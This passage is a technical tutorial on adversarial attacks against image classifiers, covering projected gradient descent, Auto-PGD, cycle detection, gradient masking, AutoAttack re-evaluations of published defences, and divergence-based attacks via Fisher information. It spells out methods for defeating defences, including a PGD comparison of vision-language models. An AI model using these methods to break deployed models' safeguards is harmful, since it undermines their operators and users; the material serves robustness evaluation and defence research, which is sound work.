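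They also derived a formula for the exact projection that takes about as much computation as ordinary soft thresholding. In simulations with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the edge of the budget while the sequential one ended far inside it. SLIDE's steps change 31 values, and switching it to the exact projection improved it slightly. The mismatch matters most for ℓ1 because its budgets are much larger (12, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞).

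### The logistic example under an ℓ2 budget

In the previous section, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 flipped the logistic classifier's prediction. The table shows the same attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, again starting from the clean input (0.5, 0.2) with steps of 0.2.

| | Before projection | After projection | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
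| Step 1 | (0.321, 0.289) | (0.321, 0.289) | 0.353 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Step 2 | (0.142, 0.379) | (0.232, 0.334) | 0.129 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

After the second step the perturbation has a length of 0.4, so the projection multiplies it by 0.75. The logit ends at 0.129, which is still positive, so the predicted class does not change. A third step would return to the same point.

Because the classifier is linear, we can confirm that no better perturbation exists by computing the lowest logit within the ℓ2 budget, w·x − ε‖w‖₂ = 0.8 − 0.3 × 2.236 = 0.129. An ℓ2 attacker would need a budget of 0.8/2.236 = 0.36 to reach the decision boundary. An ℓ1 attacker, whose best option is to change x₁ alone, would need 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the ℓ∞ attacker needed only 0.27.

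### Steps that are too large or too small

An attack that starts at the clean image can reach the edge of the budget only if the number of steps times the step size is at least ε. A random start doubles that minimum, because a value that starts at −ε must travel 2ε to reach the opposite edge.

Large steps can prevent the attack from converging. The one-dimensional loss from the previous section, 1 − (δ − 0.1)² with a budget of 0.3, has its maximum at δ = 0.1. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.2, the attack moves to 0.2. The gradient there is negative, so the next step returns to 0, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. The loss is 0.99 at both, the same as at the clean input. A step size of 0.1 would reach the maximum in one step.

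Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with fixed steps between ε/100 and 2ε on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, a later adversarial-training method. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better results in the end. They concluded that the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

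### Random starts and restarts

An ℓ2 attack on images needs a different random start from an ℓ∞ attack, because a perturbation with each value drawn separately between −ε and ε would nearly always exceed the ℓ2 budget. The teaching notebook *Adversarial Examples for ML* draws a random direction and then a length uniformly between 0 and ε. This start is valid, but it does not spread the starting points evenly over the ball. Half the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball lies within about 0.02% of the radius from its surface, so nearly all evenly spread points would start very close to the surface.

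In their ℓ1 attack, Croce and Hein replaced the purely random start with a search in larger balls. The attack spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball with three times the allowed radius, the next 30% in a ball with twice the allowed radius, and the remaining 40% in the allowed ball. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its current point into the smaller ball. They reasoned that the points with the highest loss probably lie on thin edges and corners of the ℓ1 ball, which take many steps to reach from inside it. The same points lie in the interior of a larger ball.

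An attacker who uses restarts must also decide how to divide the iterations among runs. Ten runs of 100 iterations take about as much computation as one run of 1,000. If a random start succeeds on a given image with probability 0.1 after 100 iterations, ten independent starts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A single run of 1,000 iterations improves on 10% only if the attack is still making progress after the first 100. It is therefore usually better to restart than to continue once the loss has levelled off, but restarting earlier is a poor use of iterations because every run ends too soon.

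There is some direct evidence for splitting the iterations across several restarts. Croce and Hein found that B&B, a gradient attack that follows the boundary between classes, gave much better results with ten restarts of 100 iterations than with its default single run of 1,000. However, B&B is a different algorithm from PGD, and the gain from restarts also depends on the network.

*MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra iterations and restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly in a CIFAR-10 test, and takes this as evidence that the attack had reached its full strength. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack that bounces between two points also gives the same result after 100 and 1,000 iterations, and its restarts may all have this problem if they use the same unsuitable step size.

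### Auto-PGD

In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack begins with large steps to explore the region and shortens them when progress slows.

The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ region. Each update first computes an ordinary projected step,

z = P(xₖ + η · d),

where P is the projection, η the current step size and d the steepest direction. It then combines this with the previous move:

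xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to the new one. It smooths the path when the steps are large and successive gradients point in different directions.

At set checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size is halved if either of these conditions holds:

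- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects loops that the first would miss. If an attack repeats three small rises in the loss followed by one large fall, 75% of its steps raise the loss, but it makes no overall progress.

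Whenever the step size is halved, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss found so far, so the smaller steps search around that point instead of the most recent one. Eight halvings would reduce the step from 2ε to ε/128. Because the checkpoints are set as percentages of the total number of iterations, a longer run explores for more iterations before it narrows the search. In the experiments, the loss in longer runs rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

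Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD, giving each attack five runs of 100 iterations per image. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. The fixed-step attacks use cross-entropy and no momentum. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
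| Trained with feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Trained with a restricted hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Trained with Jacobian regularisation | 1.9% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

The best fixed step differs between networks, and a bad choice can weaken the attack by ten points or more. Croce and Hein describe the attack with steps of 2ε as an informed random search because the steps are so long. They suspect that it works well on networks whose training has distorted the loss so much that following the gradient closely doesn't help. Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps, does worse than the attack with 2ε steps on the network trained with feature scattering.

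Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the strongest fixed-step version overall, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Auto-PGD mainly helps by protecting against a badly chosen step, especially on a new defence for which nobody knows the right one.

The ℓ1 version from 2021 also adjusts how many values it changes at each step. It starts with a fifth of them and later sets the number according to how many values the best perturbation so far has changed. With 100 iterations, it gave a robust accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 points lower than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks. The two attacks differ in projection, starting method and step rule, so this comparison does not show how much each contributes.

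### Stopping when the attack repeats itself

An attack used only to measure robust accuracy can stop as soon as the predicted label changes. Doldo, Everett and colleagues found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the median successful attack on the adversarially trained networks they tested took two or three iterations. They noted that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART always ran every iteration without checking for success.

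The images that resist the attack use most of the computation, because a run ends early only if the attack changes the label. For these images, the researchers looked for cycles like the one between 0 and 0.2 in the one-dimensional example. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each perturbation depends only on the previous one. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will therefore repeat the same sequence. None of the perturbations in that sequence changed the label, so continuing cannot help.

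Stopping at that point therefore gives the same robust accuracy as running the remaining iterations. The argument requires the network to give the same gradient every time it receives the same input, so it does not apply to networks with random components. An attack with a different starting point or step size may still succeed.

Cycles are common because steps of a fixed size restrict the attack to a grid. If it starts at zero with a step size of ε/4, each value can take only nine positions between −ε and ε. Most cycles probably arise when the loss keeps rising beyond the edge of the region. The projection returns the attack to the edge, and a few values switch back and forth while the rest stay at their limits. Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the edge, and these were often two steps long. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100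 (a version with 100 classes) than on ImageNet.

Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so the program stores a hash of each one, a short code computed from its values. To save time, it hashes only the dot product of the perturbation and a fixed random vector, which is a single number. Two different perturbations could in principle produce the same code and end an attack too soon, but in the tests the measured accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all 12 networks.

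The tests allowed up to 1,000 iterations per image with a step size of ε/4. Both versions stopped when the label flipped, so the savings come from detecting cycles.

| Dataset | Networks | Reduction in iterations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90–92% on four, 42% on one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95–96% on two, 46% on one |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 96% on two, under 2% on two |

On one ImageNet network, the number of iterations fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. Running time fell by similar proportions in most cases. On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no savings, the extra checks made the attack take up to 2% longer. Savings are smaller for shorter attacks because fewer runs have time to enter a cycle, but a limit of 100 iterations still saved 20–60% in several cases.

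An attacker can use the saved iterations to restart from a new random point whenever a cycle appears. With 500 iterations per image, this lowered robust accuracy on the seven CIFAR networks by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the cycle.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but one of their results conflicts with an earlier measurement. They report that a CIFAR-10 network from Carmon et al. (2019) kept 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under their own attack. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% for the same network under Auto-PGD, with the same ε and total number of iterations. The 69.35% figure may therefore come from a problem in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD. The savings from cycle detection do not depend on this comparison.

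## Why a failed attack does not prove a robust model

PGD can fail to change a model's predictions even when the model is not robust. Because PGD only tries perturbations within the budget, the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which may be much higher. For the same reason, robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation.

One misclassified image within the budget proves that a model is vulnerable. If an attack finds no such image, either none exists or the search missed one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

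In rare cases, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% at ε = 0.3. Their attacks reduced it to 93.96%, and formal verification guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between those two figures.

The problem also affects tests of newer models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* used untargeted PGD to compare LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy, particularly at larger budgets. It may be more robust, but the result would look the same if its gradients were less useful to PGD.

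A model with gradient masking has adversarial inputs within the budget, but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. Athalye and his co-authors call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows directly from a defence's design. Masking has several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Saturated softmax outputs

Write zᵢ for the score that a classifier gives class i before the softmax, pᵢ for the resulting probability and y for the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

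∇L = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i.

Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability of a wrong class, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class. With two classes, that probability is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m is the true class's logit minus the other class's. It is 0.0067 for a margin of 5, 0.000045 for a margin of 10 and 0.000000002 for a margin of 20. Taking the sign of the gradient corrects for its small size only until the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

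Suppose we multiply the weights of the logistic classifier from the previous sections by 100, to (200, −100). Its decisions stay the same, because the logit keeps its sign. But the logit at the clean input (0.5, 0.2) is now 80, and the probability p of the true class differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Software that computes p first will round it to exactly 1. The gradient (p − 1)w is then (0, 0), so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves and ends with a loss of 0. Yet at the corner (0.2, 0.5), within the same ℓ∞ budget, the logit is −10 and the loss is 10. With 32-bit numbers, only about one random start in 20 would land where the gradient is not zero.

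Croce and Hein found that PGD achieved very little on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon et al. (2019), where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any prediction.

Another remedy is to replace the cross-entropy. The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is

max zᵢ − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes.

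It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. For the rescaled logistic classifier, the gradient is (−200, 100), so PGD moves directly to the corner.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme scale could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. For scores of (6, 4, 1), where the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.13, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If we multiply the scores by 100, the cross-entropy rounds to zero and the margin loss becomes −200, but the DLR loss is still −0.4.

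Across 43 networks, the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. On individual networks, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

### Operations without a useful derivative

Some models process their input with an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

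Athalye and colleagues solved this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model unchanged to compute its output, but replaces the problematic operation with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the operation returns something close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1.

For example, suppose the logistic classifier, with its original weights, rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Its true gradient is zero except at the jumps. If the attacker treats the derivative of the rounding as 1, the gradient at the clean input is (−0.62, 0.31), as before, and the attack takes the same two steps to the corner.

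Because these gradients are approximate, the attack may need more iterations. The smooth function should replace the operation only in the gradient computation. Athalye and his co-authors found the attack far weaker, or useless, when they also used the smooth function to compute the output.

The developers of thermometer encoding designed their own attack for it, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

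Long chains of computation can have a similar effect because gradients may vanish or explode during backpropagation. PixelDefend, also from 2018, uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it. Its developers dismissed attacks through the whole chain as impractical and claimed 46% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 9%. A later section covers purification with diffusion models.

### Random components

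Some defences randomly change the input or the network on every run. A gradient from one run describes only that run, so a step that raises the loss there may lower it on the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead attacks the average loss over the model's random choices. At each step, the attacker samples several of these choices, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

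One defence from 2018 enlarged each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it to 331 × 331 pixels. The developers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 0% with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

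Another defence switched off neurons at random, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

### Gradients that lead the wrong way

An exact gradient can still lead PGD away from every adversarial input. The cross-entropy gradient above weights each wrong class by its current probability, so PGD tends to move towards the most likely wrong class, even if the budget is too small to reach it.

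Suppose the input is a single number, the true class is "cat", and the attack can change the input by any δ between −0.3 and 0.3. The score for "dog" is 1 − 2δ below the score for "cat", and the score for "fox" is 3 + 11δ below it. At δ = 0, "dog" contributes 0.52 to the gradient of the loss and "fox" contributes −0.39, so PGD increases δ. It stops at δ = 0.3, where the loss is 0.51 and the model still predicts "cat", with "dog" 0.4 below. At δ = −0.3, the loss is 0.94 and the model predicts "fox", which is 0.3 above "cat". PGD would reach this point from almost half of all random starts, but in an image with thousands of values, every random start may miss such a region.

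One remedy is to target each of several wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of them, by up to 12 points.

Another remedy is an attack that uses no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a misclassification. It uses less information than a white-box attack, so if it finds more adversarial inputs, the white-box attack's gradients are misleading.

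### Re-testing published defences

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially under each paper's stated threat model. The six had at most 9% accuracy left, not counting versions that added adversarial training. The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, one of which was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

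Breaking each defence required an attack designed for it. In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, as a minimum test for any new defence:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

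AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks without random components, and for 48 of them measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the result of a PGD attack with 180 restarts, which takes much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine cases with random components, averaging 20 gradients per step. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

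The table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. (2018) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon et al. (2019) | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang et al. (2020) | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
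| Xiao et al. (2020) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the network from Pang et al. with 89.5% accuracy, while the DLR loss reduced it to zero. On the network from Xiao et al., FAB found no adversarial images, and Square Attack did better than every gradient attack. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable component, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any network. With cross-entropy, the largest gap was 89 points.

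### Claims about Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, it samples several sets of weights and averages their predictions. Disagreement among these predictions measures uncertainty. Several papers claimed that such networks resist adversarial inputs, or can at least detect them, without adversarial training.

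In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the papers that made such claims, had public code and had not yet been refuted. Smith and Gal (2018) claimed that uncertainty helps to detect adversarial images. Carbone et al. (2020) and Bortolussi et al. (2022) claimed that predicted labels are robust because averaging over the weights makes the input gradients vanish. Zhang et al. (2021) claimed that an extra term in training improves robustness.

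All these evaluations contained errors that weakened the attack or made the detector look better than it was. The most common error was applying softmax twice. A Bayesian network usually returns probabilities, but standard attack software is designed to take scores and applies softmax to whatever it receives. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and limits the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46.

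The code for the Carbone and Bortolussi papers also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, when it should have averaged their predictions and then computed the loss. Suppose one sampled network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. With separate losses, the network that is already wrong affects the gradient with respect to the scores ten times as much as the other one. With the loss of the average prediction, the network that is still right, whose prediction the attacker needs to change, affects the gradient about 90 times as much as the other one. Large scores in these networks also produced zero gradients for many images, as in the saturated softmax above.

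Other errors each appeared in only one paper. Zhang et al.'s code computed the gradient from a single randomly sampled network and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, even though the inputs were between 0 and 1. Smith and Gal's code incorrectly clipped the values of noisy comparison images, which made these images nearly identical to one another and their uncertainty misleadingly low.

After corrections, the robust accuracy of the Carbone and Bortolussi networks on MNIST under 40-step PGD fell from 97.0% to 2.2% for weights sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and from 93.8% to 0.1% for an approximation that needs less computation. HMC is the most accurate sampling method available but is practical only for small networks. Feng and his co-authors found that the theory behind the vanishing gradients, which concerns the limit of infinite data, does not explain the reported results,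 though they do not dispute the theory itself.

They also trained their own Bayesian networks with HMC and three approximate methods, and attacked them with 40-step PGD using ten weight samples per step. At standard budgets on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks correctly classified between 0.4% and 6.7% of the images, about the same as ordinary networks.

To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected those with the highest network uncertainty first. They averaged accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. Against PGD+, the three approximate methods scored about 20% on CIFAR-10, so they mostly rejected clean images first.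 Even PGD aimed only at the label lowered their scores to between 20% and 23%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that detection failed for every method, but the HMC network scored 60.2% on MNIST under PGD+, which is better than random rejection. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.3%.

Bayesian networks can also use their uncertainty to detect unfamiliar kinds of images, such as clothing when they were trained on digits. Running PGD on the clothing images lowered the networks' uncertainty about them so much that the networks rejected the real digits instead. Detection scores fell from about 84% to 15–20% for the approximate methods and to 47% for HMC.

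### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 186 adversarially trained models and gives these figures for the most robust one on each benchmark:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
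| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% on the first of these benchmarks, about 31 points below the best result. Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and all four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training.

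These figures are still upper bounds, and sources disagree about the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network, from Bartoldson and co-authors, first on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the leaderboard gives two numbers for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes these as the AutoAttack result and the best known estimate of robust accuracy.

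Results reported under the name AutoAttack are not always comparable either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about half a point above the leaderboard's.

### Checks for an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, which give five checks:

- Iterative attacks should succeed more often than one-step attacks.
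- White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box attacks. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this check before anyone had broken it. It kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made for another network.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, should not find adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none.
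- A larger budget should give a higher success rate.
- Success should reach 100% when the budget is large enough. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give all of them the same label, so on a balanced ten-class dataset its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves more than that, the attack is at fault.

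Failing a check shows that something is wrong, but a defence can pass all five and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although it misses some cases of masking in defences that add random noise.

Feng and colleagues add checks on the attack code. The evaluator should monitor the gradients for zeros, make sure the software applies the softmax only once, and keep random components switched on while holding the normalisation layers fixed. If PGD still fails, they recommend AutoAttack and an attack designed for the model, such as PGD+ for an uncertainty-based detector.

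Athalye and his co-authors consider such an adaptive attack necessary for any proposed defence. The attacker designs it once the defence is final, and may use every detail of the defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

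## Attacking a divergence: why the clean input gives no gradient

An attacker who has no labels can run PGD on a divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The problem becomes to

maximise D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker computes the clean output once and holds it fixed, so only the second distribution changes during the attack. With this loss, PGD never moves if it starts at the clean input.

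### The zero gradient

At δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where a smooth function has a zero gradient.

A short calculation gives the same result for the KL divergence. Let pᵢ be the clean probability of outcome i and qᵢ the perturbed one. Only the term −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ depends on δ, and its gradient is −Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ)∇qᵢ. At δ = 0 every ratio pᵢ/qᵢ equals 1, so the gradient becomes −Σ ∇qᵢ = −∇Σ qᵢ. This is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for every input. For densities, integrals replace the sums.

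For the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with weights w = (2, −1) and a clean logit of 0.8, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the clean input was (−0.62, 0.31). The gradient of the KL divergence is (q − p)w, where p = 0.69 is the probability of class 1 for the clean input and q is the probability of class 1 for the perturbed input. At the clean input q equals p, so the gradient is (0, 0).

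The sign of zero is zero, so an ℓ∞ attack stays at the clean input however many iterations it runs. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, which is also zero, so its step is undefined. FGSM cannot work on this loss because it computes its only gradient at the clean input. Rounding errors may leave tiny non-zero values in the gradient, and taking the sign turns these into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions.

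An evaluator who overlooks the zero gradient at the clean input could measure a divergence of zero and conclude that the model is perfectly stable. Unlike gradient masking, this zero gradient occurs in every smooth model, however vulnerable, and the attacker can avoid it by starting from another point. The second derivatives of the divergence at the clean input show which directions increase it.

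### The second-order expansion

Let gᵢ be the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to the input, and Hᵢ the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation,

log qᵢ ≈ log pᵢ + gᵢ·δ + ½ δᵀHᵢδ.

Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

D ≈ −Σ pᵢ(gᵢ·δ) − ½ Σ pᵢ δᵀHᵢδ.

The first sum is zero, because pᵢgᵢ is the gradient of pᵢ and these gradients cancel, as above. For the second sum, differentiating the logarithm twice shows that Hᵢ equals the second derivatives of pᵢ divided by pᵢ, minus gᵢgᵢᵀ. After weighting by pᵢ and summing, the second derivatives of the probabilities cancel too. What remains is

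D ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix of the input. Statisticians normally define Fisher information with respect to a model's parameters, but here the derivatives are with respect to the input, as *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) points out. δᵀFδ equals Σ pᵢ(gᵢ·δ)², which is, to first order, the average squared change in the log-probabilities.

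The error of the quadratic approximation shrinks with the cube of the perturbation's size, according to *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019). For small perturbations, halving δ therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The increase in cross-entropy with a fixed label is instead roughly proportional to the size of δ, because the gradient of the cross-entropy at the clean input is usually not zero.

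The formula is exact for every δ when the model returns a Gaussian with mean θ·x and fixed standard deviation σ. The divergence is then (θ·δ)²/(2σ²), which has no higher-order terms.

### The best small ℓ2 attack

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. F has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and none of its eigenvalues λₖ is negative. If δ has a component cₖ along eigenvector k, then

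½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ λₖcₖ².

An ℓ2 budget limits Σ cₖ² to ε². The best small perturbation uses the whole budget on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Scaled to length ε, this eigenvector causes a divergence of about ½ε²λ₁.

Small steps in most directions barely change the divergence. For a classifier with K classes, F has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because it is built from K gradients whose probability-weighted sum is zero. A ten-class classifier of 784-pixel digits therefore has at least 775 perpendicular directions in which the divergence is zero to second order.

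Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned this result into the one-step spectral attack. For a photograph with 150,000 input values, F would have 22.5 billion entries, so they never build the matrix. They compute its product with a direction d using only the class gradients, since Fd = Σ pᵢ(gᵢ·d)gᵢ. On ImageNet this took 48 seconds. They reduced the time to 3 seconds by sampling classes from the model's output, drawing about one sample for every five classes.

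They compared the attack with a single step along the gradient of the label's loss, measuring the average length of the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The attack reduced this average from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, but only from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. Across 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with a larger eigenvalue λ₁ needed smaller perturbations to change the label. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019) targets the same eigenvalue as a defence.

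### Virtual adversarial training

Research on training with few labels produced a way to find the top eigenvector with less computation. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) searched for the small perturbation that most changes a model's output distribution, then adjusted the weights to reduce that change. They called the method "virtual" because it uses the model's own output in place of a label, so it also works on unlabelled examples.

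The gradient of ½ δᵀFδ is Fδ, so the gradient at a nearby point ξd, where d is a direction of length 1 and ξ is a small number, is approximately ξFd. This finite-difference estimate would normally require subtracting the gradient at the starting point, but that gradient is zero here. The search therefore needs only one backpropagation through the network to estimate Fd for any direction d.

The second fact is that repeated multiplication by a matrix turns almost any direction towards the top eigenvector. This procedure is known as power iteration. Each multiplication scales the component along eigenvector k by λₖ, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. The whole search is:

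```
d ← random direction of length 1
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + δ)) at δ = ξd
    d ← g / ‖g‖₂
return εd
```

Dividing by the length removes the unknown scale ξ. The search fails only if the first d is exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvector, which has probability zero for a random direction.

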